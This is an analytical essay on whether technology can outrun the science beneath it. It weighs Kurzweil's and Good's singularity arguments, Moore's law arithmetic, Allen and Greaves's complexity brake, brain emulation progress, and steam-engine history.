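# Can technology outrun the science beneath it? The question in arguments about the singularity

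## The singularity, Moore's law and the two kinds of progress

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machines surpass human intelligence and technology changes too fast to foresee. People who expect one usually point to computers, which engineers have made faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential pace for decades, and they assume that pace will continue until machines are more intelligent than people. Critics reply that nobody can build such a machine without a scientific understanding of intelligence, and that science does not advance on such a regular schedule. The dispute raises the more general question of how far technology can get ahead of the science beneath it, and for how long.

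### Three versions of the claim

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

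Good's argument does not depend on a trend in computing speed. If computers doubled in speed only once a century, the argument would still hold, but the explosion would come later. Good thought that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, but he listed this among his opinions, and he was wrong. The argument is weaker in another respect, because even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it would be or how long the work would take. If every generation brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would be no more than twice the first, and machines would improve without an explosion.

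Good also thought the machine's builders would need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, than anyone did in 1965. But he expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units that learns from reward and punishment much as a child does. He thought such a network could pick up the meanings of words without its designers first working out a theory of meaning. They would still have to choose its parameters well, and he recommended doing so through the usual mixture of speculation, theory and experiment.

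In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) popularized the term "singularity" and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Three of the four depend largely on computer hardware, and he based the date largely on the steady progress of hardware. For what happens afterwards he relied instead on Good's idea, arguing that a greater-than-human intelligence can produce a still greater one in a shorter time.

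Vinge noted that John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" before him, in a conversation about ever-faster technical change that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. He himself considered superhuman intellect essential, because without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He also described a failed singularity, in which hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had automated the design work that further improvement required. In that scenario the hardware trend depends on machines taking over the design work, so his two supports are less separate than they first appear.

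The inventor Ray Kurzweil rests nearly his whole argument on the trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) claims that information technologies improve exponentially across successive technical paradigms, or basic methods of doing the job. He argues that progress compounds because engineers use the best tools of one stage to make the tools of the next, and that the rate of compounding rises because success attracts money and people. Each method eventually reaches its limits, he says, but another then replaces it and the growth continues. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

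Kurzweil argued that because the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, people would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in only 25 years. This estimate is generous, since it matches a count that credits each decade with the speed reached only at its end, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the last five years. If the speed rises smoothly, 25 years yield about 67 years of progress. Progress still accelerates under this count, but the example shows how sensitive such forecasts are to small choices in the calculation.

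In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) used the law to predict effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and machines that could pass for human in conversation by the end of that decade. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives 2045 as his date for the singularity. Self-improving machines have a secondary role in his account, taking over when people become too slow to keep progress on the curve.

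Kurzweil wrote that his whole story presupposes that people can understand their own intelligence. He expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling yearly, and he counted the amount of human knowledge among the quantities that double about every year. So he and his critics agree that the science of mind is necessary, but disagree about whether it will progress exponentially.

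An objection to extrapolating trends therefore threatens Kurzweil's whole case and Vinge's dates, but doesn't affect Good's argument. An objection to self-improvement mainly weakens Good's argument and the runaway that Vinge built on it.

### Moore's law and the arithmetic of doubling

Behind most of the dates stands Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and Gordon Moore, who noted the two-year pace in the mid-1970s, was a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. If a chip starts with N₀ transistors, its successor t years later has

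N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/2).

If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by about 41% a year. It doubles five times in ten years, which multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32, and twenty times in forty years, which multiplies it by 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If chips start with a thousand transistors, those made a decade later have 32,000, and those made four decades later have more than a billion.

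Not everyone uses the two-year figure. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy), used 18 months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also gave 18 months, and added that the newest data then suggested 12. Over a decade the choice matters moderately, and over forty years it swamps everything else:

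| Doubling time | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 32-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| 18 months | about 100-fold | about 107 million-fold |
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | about 1.1 trillion-fold |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Moore counted transistors, while Felten and Bostrom meant computer speed. Kurzweil pointed out that electrons travel less far in a denser chip, so twice as many transistors also run twice as fast. On that basis, computing power quadruples every 24 months, equivalent to doubling every 12. In what follows, Moore's law means that the transistor count doubles every two years.

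Exponential growth is common. Felten's examples are a bank account at 1% interest, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3%, which doubles in about 23. Computing stands out for the speed of its growth. But an exponential curve never reaches a singularity in the mathematician's sense, a point where a quantity passes every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. To reach one, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking towards zero, for example by halving from two years to one year to six months and so on, which would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect this, and Kurzweil concedes that his growth rates stay finite.

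Felten went further and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the post that human population did so over the long run, with growth rising from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He too expected such acceleration to end eventually, but asked whether it would end before or after growth reached 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity even if mathematicians would not.

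### Knowing how nature behaves and knowing how to do things

Moore's law describes an improvement in a product. Making a chip with a billion transistors is remarkable, but the transistor count alone doesn't show how much physics anyone had to learn to make it, let alone whether anyone learned how thinking works. Those questions require distinguishing progress in technology from progress in science.

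Scientific progress is growth in what people know and can explain, while technological progress is growth in what they can make or do. Technological progress is much easier to plot because it is usually measured by performance and cost. Everyone can agree that a chip has twice as many transistors as the last one, but nobody has a unit for measuring whether biologists know twice as much as they did. Researchers can count papers or measure the resolution of brain scans, but they could collect many finer scans and still have no idea what the brain is doing.

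In the fairly strict sense needed here, "understanding" means an explanation good enough to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. A baker whose loaves always rise has a reliable method, but she understands something about bread if she can correctly predict, before trying it, what will happen to the loaf when she halves the yeast and doubles the waiting time.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, distinguishes propositional knowledge from prescriptive knowledge. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves, for example that yeast gives off gas as it feeds on sugar, and it is either right or wrong. Prescriptive knowledge is about how to do something, as in a bread recipe, and it either succeeds or fails. Mokyr adds that patent law makes the same distinction, since an inventor can patent a diesel engine but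 an astronomer cannot patent Neptune, which existed before anyone found it.

The two are connected, because every recipe exploits some regularity in nature. Mokyr calls the knowledge of nature that supports a technique its epistemic base. At the narrowest, people know only that the technique works. Mokyr counts even this as propositional knowledge, since it is a fact about nature that yeast, flour and heat give bread. So no technology runs ahead of *all* knowledge of nature. When people say that a technology has no science behind it, they mean that its base is narrow and contains no explanation.

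Mokyr describes the world before 1750 as one of engineering without mechanics and medicine without microbiology. People made many fine inventions, but he thinks their base of knowledge was too narrow for technology to drive sustained economic growth. If he is right, getting a technology to work and continuing to improve it may require quite different things from science.

### Three ways to outrun science

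"Technology can outrun science" may mean that a technology comes before its theory, that it improves faster than its theory, or that it keeps improving while its theory stays the same. An example that supports one of these claims may not support the others.

Chemists might find a painkiller by testing thousands of compounds. Doctors would know from trials that it works and at what dose, but nobody would know what it does in the body. The drug would have outrun its theory in time, and this would remain true even if biologists worked out the mechanism thirty years later.

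A single drug has no rate of improvement, so suppose the chemists bring out a new version every five years, each relieving the same pain at half the previous dose, while the biologists make slow progress on the mechanism. Saying that the drug is improving faster than its theory seems natural, but it compares halvings of a dose with findings about cells, which have no common unit. It also leaves open whether the drug's progress depends on the theory's. Every new version might rest on some small finding from the biologists, in which case the drug would improve faster than the theory but stop improving as soon as the theory did.

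Persistence rules that dependence out, so it is the hardest of the three to establish. The mechanism would have to remain no better understood than at the start while the versions kept improving. The chemists could manage this for a while by swapping one part of the molecule at a time and testing the result. But they could not predict which swap would help, because by the definition above they do not understand the drug, and they might eventually run out of useful swaps. Success after two rounds would show very little about the twentieth. One would also have to specify which theory is not advancing. The chemists know a great deal about making molecules, and if that knowledge is growing, it may be the source of the improvement.

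Kurzweil's singularity forecast requires his curve to continue for decades, and Good's requires an intelligence explosion to continue through many generations of machines. A list of inventions that came before their theories, however long, does not settle whether either can happen.

The dispute involves three questions, which need not have the same answer. The first is whether an exponential trend needs new science to continue, or whether engineers can sustain it with existing knowledge and a lot of testing. Kurzweil's law and the dates that other people take from Moore's law depend on the answer. The second is whether engineers can build a mind without understanding it. Good half expected that they could, at least for language. A smooth hardware trend would not settle this, since a fast enough computer may still lack the right program. The third is whether self-improvement can continue without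 understanding. A machine that redesigns itself may be like the chemists with their painkiller, able to test a change but not to predict its effect. Its progress would then depend largely on how quickly it can test changes and how many useful ones are left to find.

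## The argument that a singularity must wait for science

Critics of the singularity often accept that computers will keep getting faster for some time, but they doubt that anyone will know what to run on them. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known case for this doubt in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Allen and Greaves, in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, allowed that a singularity might come one day but thought it was a very long way off. Their argument runs as follows:

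1. A machine more intelligent than people needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. Nobody can create that software without first having a scientific understanding of cognition.
3. Scientific understanding of cognition does not grow exponentially.
4. So the singularity is not near, and will not arrive around 2045 as Kurzweil expects.

Few people dispute the need for new software, and Kurzweil himself made separate forecasts for it. The disagreement is over whether the software has to wait for a science of cognition, and whether that science advances slowly. The conclusion also depends on scientists still having a great deal to learn, a premise missing from the list. If they had nearly finished, even slow progress would get them there soon. Allen and Greaves supplied this premise by saying that researchers were only scraping the surface of human cognition, which is plausible but hard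 to turn into a date.

Allen and Greaves did consider ways around a full theory of the mind. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, AI Impacts' summary of their essay, lists three routes to the software: a detailed science of the brain, a copy of a brain, and something equivalent built from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045, because researchers would still have to know how a brain's parts behave to copy it, and AI research didn't seem to be improving exponentially.

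### Why more data may not bring more understanding

Kurzweil expected brain science to speed up because its instruments were improving exponentially. In *The Singularity is Far* (July 2011), the neurobiologist David Linden accepted Kurzweil's claim about the instruments. He also agreed that the mind resides entirely in the brain or nervous system, with no soul that a copy would lack. But he disagreed that exponentially growing data would lead to exponentially growing understanding. Understanding in biology, he wrote, was on a "stubbornly linear trajectory".

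Linden's main example is the human genome. Sequencing became exponentially faster and cheaper, and biologists learned useful things from the results, including that repeated stretches of chromosome are more common than they had thought and that people have fewer genes than they had predicted, with more complicated controls. But nobody could look at the finished sequence and see what makes us human, or how a fertilized egg becomes a baby. Linden was more impressed by the discovery that methylation, a chemical change to DNA, helps to silence genes. He credited that discovery, and most other important ones in the field, to slow, small-scale research.

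Linden made the same point about the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, which Paul Allen's own institute produced. He called it a wonderful tool but said it had led to few "Eureka!" moments. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) had already made a similar argument about the "lab on a chip", a device that takes many measurements from one drop of blood. He argued that nobody could do much with the extra measurements without great advances in pathology and physiology, and that doctors already had more data than they could put to good use.

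These examples show that data can pile up much faster than insight, but not that insight grows in a straight line, since Linden has no unit for measuring it. Kurzweil has the same problem. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) complained that Kurzweil had given no baseline for his exponential and no way to measure how much scientists know, how much they need to know or how fast they are learning. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint about Allen. Linden's examples therefore undermine Kurzweil's main reason for expecting a rapid science of the brain, but they don't show how fast that science is actually advancing.

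Nordmann went further and doubted that technology itself was accelerating. Born in 1956, he compared his life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had made far less difference. His comparison is a useful warning against judging all technology by computing. But it depends on which inventions one counts, and fast progress in computing might be enough for a singularity even if cars and medicine stopped improving.

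### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued that science advances irregularly, with long stretches of laboratory work between unpredictable insights. Occasionally, a new paradigm also makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. One of their examples is the discovery of long-term potentiation, in which a connection between neurons stays stronger for a long time after repeated use. This irregularity makes any forecast less certain, including theirs, but it doesn't by itself imply a later singularity, since an unpredictable breakthrough may come early.

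Their claim about complexity is stronger. They argued that each advance in understanding a natural system typically makes the next one harder, because researchers need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They wrote that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain over millions of years to do a particular thing. An engineer can therefore apply an understanding of one transistor to all the others, but a neuroscientist who understands the retina still has most of the work to do on memory.

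The brake is a generalization from the history of science, and it has exceptions. A reader of Kling's post offered Newton as one. Newton's theory covered falling apples, the tides and the orbits of planets, so his successors could learn one theory instead of several. Nobody knows whether a theory will do the same for the study of cognition. Even where the brake applies, it doesn't determine how fast science moves. If each step takes twice as much work as the last but has twice as many researchers working on it, the steps still come at a steady pace.

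In *Kurzweil responds*, published on 19 October, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. They had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and could stop working. Kurzweil replied that the molecules in a gas move at random, yet the gas as a whole behaves very predictably. In the same way, he argued, nobody can predict a single technology project, but the overall price and capacity of computers follow a smooth path, and when one paradigm runs out, research pressure produces the next. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the exchange.

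Kurzweil's analogy between technological progress and a gas is weak. A gas contains a vast number of molecules that behave the same way every year, and physicists can derive the behaviour of the whole from that of the parts. There are far fewer computer projects, many of them depend on the same investors and suppliers, and nobody has derived an exponential curve from them. His smooth curves also show the price and capacity of machines, whereas Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about the science of the brain, for which he had no such curve.

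### The genome as a limit on the brain's design

Kurzweil's better reply was that scientists may have less to understand than Allen and Greaves supposed. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, reposted from Myers, gives Kurzweil's rounded figure of 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, so Kurzweil estimated that compression would reduce it to tens of millions of bytes. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated the useful part at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

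A human brain, however, has about 100 trillion connections. If every circuit had its own design, as Allen and Greaves seemed to say, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, more than the genome can hold. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must consist largely of a few patterns repeated many times. The cerebellum, for example, contains a module of four types of neuron that repeats about ten billion times. He thought about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed.

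Myers had attacked this argument a year before the exchange with Allen. He wrote that the genome only starts the process of development, which adds information at every stage. He compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that the operating systems and games that run on it must be simple. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but he said that each neuron is also unique in ways that matter and that the genome doesn't specify.

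The comparison with a chip is misleading, because programmers write the games separately and nobody writes software into an embryo. Whatever a newborn's brain contains beyond the genome has to come from chemistry, conditions in the womb or chance. Someone who wanted to copy a particular person would need the differences that arise by chance, as Myers says, but someone who wanted to build an intelligent machine might not, since a different set of accidents would presumably have produced a working brain too. Experience adds a great deal of information after birth, but Kurzweil pointed out that AI systems can also learn from experience.

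He is probably right, then, that the inherited design is fairly small, but a small design can still be very hard to discover. The genome produces a brain only inside living cells, through a process that depends heavily on their chemistry, and anyone who wanted to run the genome as a program would have to simulate that chemistry. A few lines of code can generate a million digits that look random, and somebody who has only the digits may never recover the code. The complexity brake concerns how much work discovery takes, and we can infer little about that from the size of the genome.

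### Putting numbers on the distance

The economist Robin Hanson was willing to defer to Linden about brain science, but he wanted numbers. To say that linear progress cannot finish by 2040, one needs some idea of how far scientists have come and how fast they are moving. In his example, scientists are 20% of the way to understanding the brain and gain another 5% of the total every decade, so the remaining 80% would take 160 years.

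The table below varies the starting point and adds an exponential case in which understanding doubles every ten years.

| Share already understood | Years left at 5 percentage points a decade | Years left if understanding doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 66 |
| 20% | 160 | 23 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | 40 | 3 |

Exponential progress finishes much sooner than linear progress from the same starting point. But slow linear progress that starts at 80% can finish before exponential progress that starts at 1%. So even if Linden and Allen are right that understanding does not grow exponentially, it doesn't follow that the singularity is far away.

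The percentage is the weak point in this exercise, since nobody can say what share of a subject they have mastered without knowing how big the subject is. If the complexity brake is real, researchers will keep finding that more remains than they thought, and an honest estimate could fall from 20% to 15% after a decade of good work. Hanson's question is still fair, because anyone who gives or rejects a date relies on some such estimate.

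### Copying a brain without a theory of the mind

Hanson also thought Linden was asking for more science than whole brain emulation required. Emulation means copying a brain's structure into software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. According to Hanson, engineers would need a scan of how the cells connect and good models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its internal state. They would not need to know how the cells together produce perception or decisions. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared emulation to moving an old program to a new computer.

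Others made the same reply to Allen. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* describes emulation as reusing the software for intelligence that evolution produced, whereas other kinds of AI require reinventing it to some degree.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the technical requirements for brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes them as scanners that can image the brain finely enough, a way to translate the scans into working models, and computers big enough to run those models. It also attributes to the roadmap an estimate of about a 50% chance that emulation will arrive by 2064, with the date depending heavily on which features of neurons turn out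 to matter. Engineers can track scanning resolution and computing speed fairly easily, but progress on translation is much harder to measure, and translation still requires an understanding of the brain.

Allen and Greaves had seen this difficulty. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a diagram of its anatomy alone. Kurzweil largely agreed. He said he wanted to learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, and then use the methods in AI, rather than simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without knowing what its parts do. But he added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. This is a stronger objection to Allen and Greaves's argument than the size of the genome, because it suggests that the software may not have to wait for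 the science. Neural networks have since learned to converse and write programs without a theory of cognition.

The writer Timothy Lee thought that even copying the brain would fail. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, he argued that one computer can emulate another because people designed both. The designers wrote a specification, which tells an engineer exactly what to reproduce and what to ignore. The brain has no specification, so a modeller has to guess which details to leave out. Lee expected small errors to build up, as they do in a long-range weather forecast, until the model no longer behaved like the brain.

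Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, answered that natural selection did design the brain, in the sense that it shaped the brain to process signals. A signal processor has to keep a reliable relation between its inputs and outputs. It contains vastly more physical detail than the signals do, and it works only if most of that detail does not disturb them. Hanson called this decoupling. The weather was not shaped to process signals, so there is no reason to expect it to decouple. As evidence that the brain does, he noted that people still function reasonably well after a knock on the head or with moderate amounts of a drug in their blood. He also mentioned the 200,000 people who used artificial ears, which don't simulate a natural ear in physical detail. His argument did not require a perfect copy of the brain, because an emulation that performed like a person on mild drugs could still do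 most jobs.

In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee thought the artificial ear supported his own side, since nobody had made one by scanning a natural ear and copying it. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they built a device that did this in its own way. Nobody knows in nearly as much detail what the parts of the brain do. If engineers must first find out which signals matter and how each part transforms them, Lee argued, then they do have to understand how the brain works.

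Econlib (2012) published a different objection, that anything, even a rock, can be called a signal processor, so calling the brain one implies nothing of substance. Hanson did not rely on the label alone, though the objection would be a good reply if he had. He also made a falsifiable claim, that a fairly simple model of each type of cell, leaving out most of its chemistry, would reproduce what the brain does.

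Much of the disagreement is about what people need to understand. A scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read, but he has to know which marks are letters and which are stains. Engineers emulating a brain are in much the same position. They don't need a theory of cognition, so Allen and Greaves asked for too much. But the engineers do need to know which features of a cell affect its signals. That is still a scientific question, and the complexity brake may apply to it too.

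Lee also used the example of proteins. Biologists knew proteins' amino acid sequences and much of the chemistry by which they fold. Yet in January 2011 he thought that even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". Less than ten years later, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It learned from databases that biologists had filled over decades, without simulating the folding itself. The data led to a new capability, though hardly the kind of insight that Linden had in mind. Nobody has a comparable database that matches brains to their behaviour, so the same method may not work for emulation.

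### The worm, the fly and the mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. If a wiring diagram were enough to copy a nervous system, someone would probably have built a working simulation of the worm decades ago.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review the field's progress since the 2008 roadmap. They distinguish a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. For example, if a language model that learned to write like someone from their diary were asked about a childhood memory the diary omits, it would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

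By this standard, nobody has yet fully emulated the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on its wiring, with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but researchers can't yet work out from it how each one behaves. Most models also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond. Recordings of neural activity help, but models with different internal settings can often fit the same recordings equally well. To choose between them, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what happens to the others.

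A model that passed such tests would have the predictive power that understanding requires, but the researchers might still be unable to explain how it made its predictions. Some people expect the model to help them find that explanation later. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that people will come to understand neuroscience by building brains in software, whereas Allen and Greaves assumed that the understanding had to come first.

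Slow progress in emulating the worm doesn't prove that emulation is impossible, because very few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are directly pursuing brain emulation. A companion document, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain in enough detail to capture every signal from every neuron.

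More recent maps are larger. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, along with recordings of activity from many of the same neurons. Models of the whole fly brain reproduce some known circuit behaviour, which is encouraging, but predicting something unknown would be a harder test. The mouse data are valuable because researchers rarely have both structure and activity from the same animal, but the map covers less than one per cent of one brain.

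*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into scanning a brain and making the scan work. Scanning has improved. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 in the original work on the worm and roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That is a 165-fold fall in almost forty years, or a halving about every five years. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map, and human neurons are probably harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

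Even the growth of data is slow by the standards of computing. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* estimates that the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, whereas Moore's law gives 32-fold. The full report gives a faster rate for recordings of neural activity, about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, but Moore's law would give about 360-fold over the same period. These trends are exponential, as Kurzweil predicted, but much slower than the yearly doubling he reported for the resolution of brain scanners. They are also trends in data, so Linden's objection still applies.

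Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations approaching the scale of a human brain on large clusters of graphics processors, though with highly simplified neurons. This fits Allen and Greaves's view that hardware is not enough, since researchers can run a network almost as big as a brain but don't know how to make it behave like one. The companion document suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. That estimate comes from people who want to attract funding for the work, but it gives the field a fairly clear test that is cheap compared with copying a human brain.

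### Evolution as an example

Another argument against waiting for a theory of the mind is that natural selection produced human intelligence through variation and survival, without any understanding. Understanding is therefore not strictly necessary for making a mind, and engineers might make one through a similar search.

The difficulty is the amount of work the search would take. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, and it tested each variation on animals living in a real environment. Engineers cannot repeat all of that, but they can select directly for intelligence, whereas evolution favors it only when it helps an animal reproduce. They can also combine good parts from unrelated designs. Nobody knows how much work these advantages would save.

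Our existence proves that a blind search can produce intelligence, but not that it usually does. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have pointed out, only intelligent creatures can ask how easily intelligence evolves. Even if evolution failed to produce intelligence on nearly every planet where life began, everyone who asked the question would live on a planet where it had succeeded.

Some people concluded that engineers should copy what evolution produced instead of repeating its search. The blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) favoured emulation because nature had already done so much to optimize the brain, and doubted that AI would get very far in the near term without using the one existing model. Language models have since come a long way without a scan of any brain, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so in a way they are copies of human behaviour.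 The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* quotes Max Schons, who led the 2025 project on brain emulation, as saying that large language models are "in a sense" brain simulators.

### Reading speech from the brain

Nordmann's essay contains a smaller example that is easier to check. In 2002, he wrote, people could send 2 bits a minute from their brains to a computer, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 the brain would communicate with computers as fast as people speak. Nordmann thought this ignored the real limit, the great concentration a person needed to send each bit. He argued that scientists would have to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain to remove that limit.

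The arithmetic behind the forecast was also shaky. If people speak 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word, speech carries 6,000 bits a minute at Nordmann's rate of eight bits a letter. If the speed of brain interfaces had continued to grow 20-fold every four years, it would have passed that mark in 2012. If it had kept growing by the same amount each year, it would have reached only about 173 bits a minute, or roughly four words, by 2020. Two measurements are too few to determine which curve to use, and neither curve reaches the speed of speech in 2020.

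In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported a device that let a woman with paralysis communicate at 62 words a minute. It got about a quarter of her words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The next year a team at the University of California, Davis, reported a device that got more than 97% of words right with a vocabulary of the same size, though its user conversed at only about 32 words a minute. So the forecast for 2020 was too optimistic, but progress was remarkable. If we ignore errors, 62 words a minute is about 2,500 bits a minute by Nordmann's count, or 62 times the figure for 2006. That is a doubling about every three years, although the early and late devices may have worked quite differently.

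Both teams placed electrodes in an area that controls the movements of speech and asked the user to try to say sentences. A neural network learned from these attempts to match patterns of activity to the sounds of speech, and a language model then picked the most likely words. The researchers didn't need to know what each neuron contributed. They used established brain science to decide roughly where to put the electrodes, but it was an imperfect guide. The Stanford team also recorded from part of Broca's area, which textbooks associate with producing speech, and found almost nothing useful there.

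Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from better recordings and trained decoders, and little from any new theory of thought. Nordmann was too pessimistic if he meant that fast communication had to wait for such a theory. But the devices pick up a person's attempts to move the mouth and tongue, which are much easier to identify than thoughts. They do not provide the "true mind-machine interface" he had in mind, and he may still be right that such an interface would require far more knowledge of the brain.

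## How engineering has worked without theory

Engineers have often had to work without a theory, as the teams that decoded speech from the brain did. They can measure how well a machine works, change something and measure again, sometimes for generations before anyone explains the results.

### The steam engine before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, built the first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The pressure of the outside air then pushed the piston down. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the coal. In 1765 James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which let the cylinder stay hot, and he had full-size engines running by 1776.

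The theory came much later. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that an engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures it operates between, but few engineers read him. Rudolf Clausius reconciled Carnot's result with the conservation of energy in 1850, 138 years after Newcomen's engine. So the steam engine outran its theory in the first sense, by coming before it.

Steam engines also improved a great deal in the meantime. Engineers measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its "duty", the pounds of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel of coal. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) gives an average duty of 5.59 million for Newcomen engines in 1769. Around that time the engineer John Smeaton built an experimental engine at his house and varied its parts one at a time. His improved engine of 1772 reached 9.45 million with no change to the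 basic design.

The biggest later gains came in Cornwall, where the tin and copper mines paid heavily for coal brought in by sea. From 1811 the mine owners sponsored a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design, operation and duty of the county's pumping engines. Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that this let engineers see which designs worked best and build on one another's results. Investors often owned shares in several mines, so they had reason to want every engine in the district to improve. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) quotes the engineer William Pole's finding that average duty rose from 28 million to above 50 million between 1821 and 1844.

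| Engine | Duty (millions) | Multiple of the 1769 average |
|---|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine, 1769 | 5.59 | 1 |
| Smeaton's improved engine, 1772 | 9.45 | 1.7 |
| Watt's pumping engine, fully developed | 26 | 4.7 |
| Average Cornish engine, 1844 | over 50 | about 9 |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | over 100 | about 18 |

A ninefold rise in 75 years is impressive, but it amounts to doubling about every 24 years, about twelve times slower than Moore's law. The ninefold figure is also slightly too high, because a Cornish bushel of coal weighed 94 pounds and Smeaton's weighed 84.

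Many engineers outside Cornwall did not believe the Cornish figures. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Engineers who trusted the theory would have concluded that improvement beyond that was impossible, but the best Cornish engines had passed the limit years earlier. That same year a London waterworks bought a used Cornish engine on condition that it achieve 90 million for twelve months. The waterworks' engineer, Thomas Wicksteed, measured about 91 million, against 40 million for a Boulton and Watt engine. *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) still treats Lean's reports as a good source.

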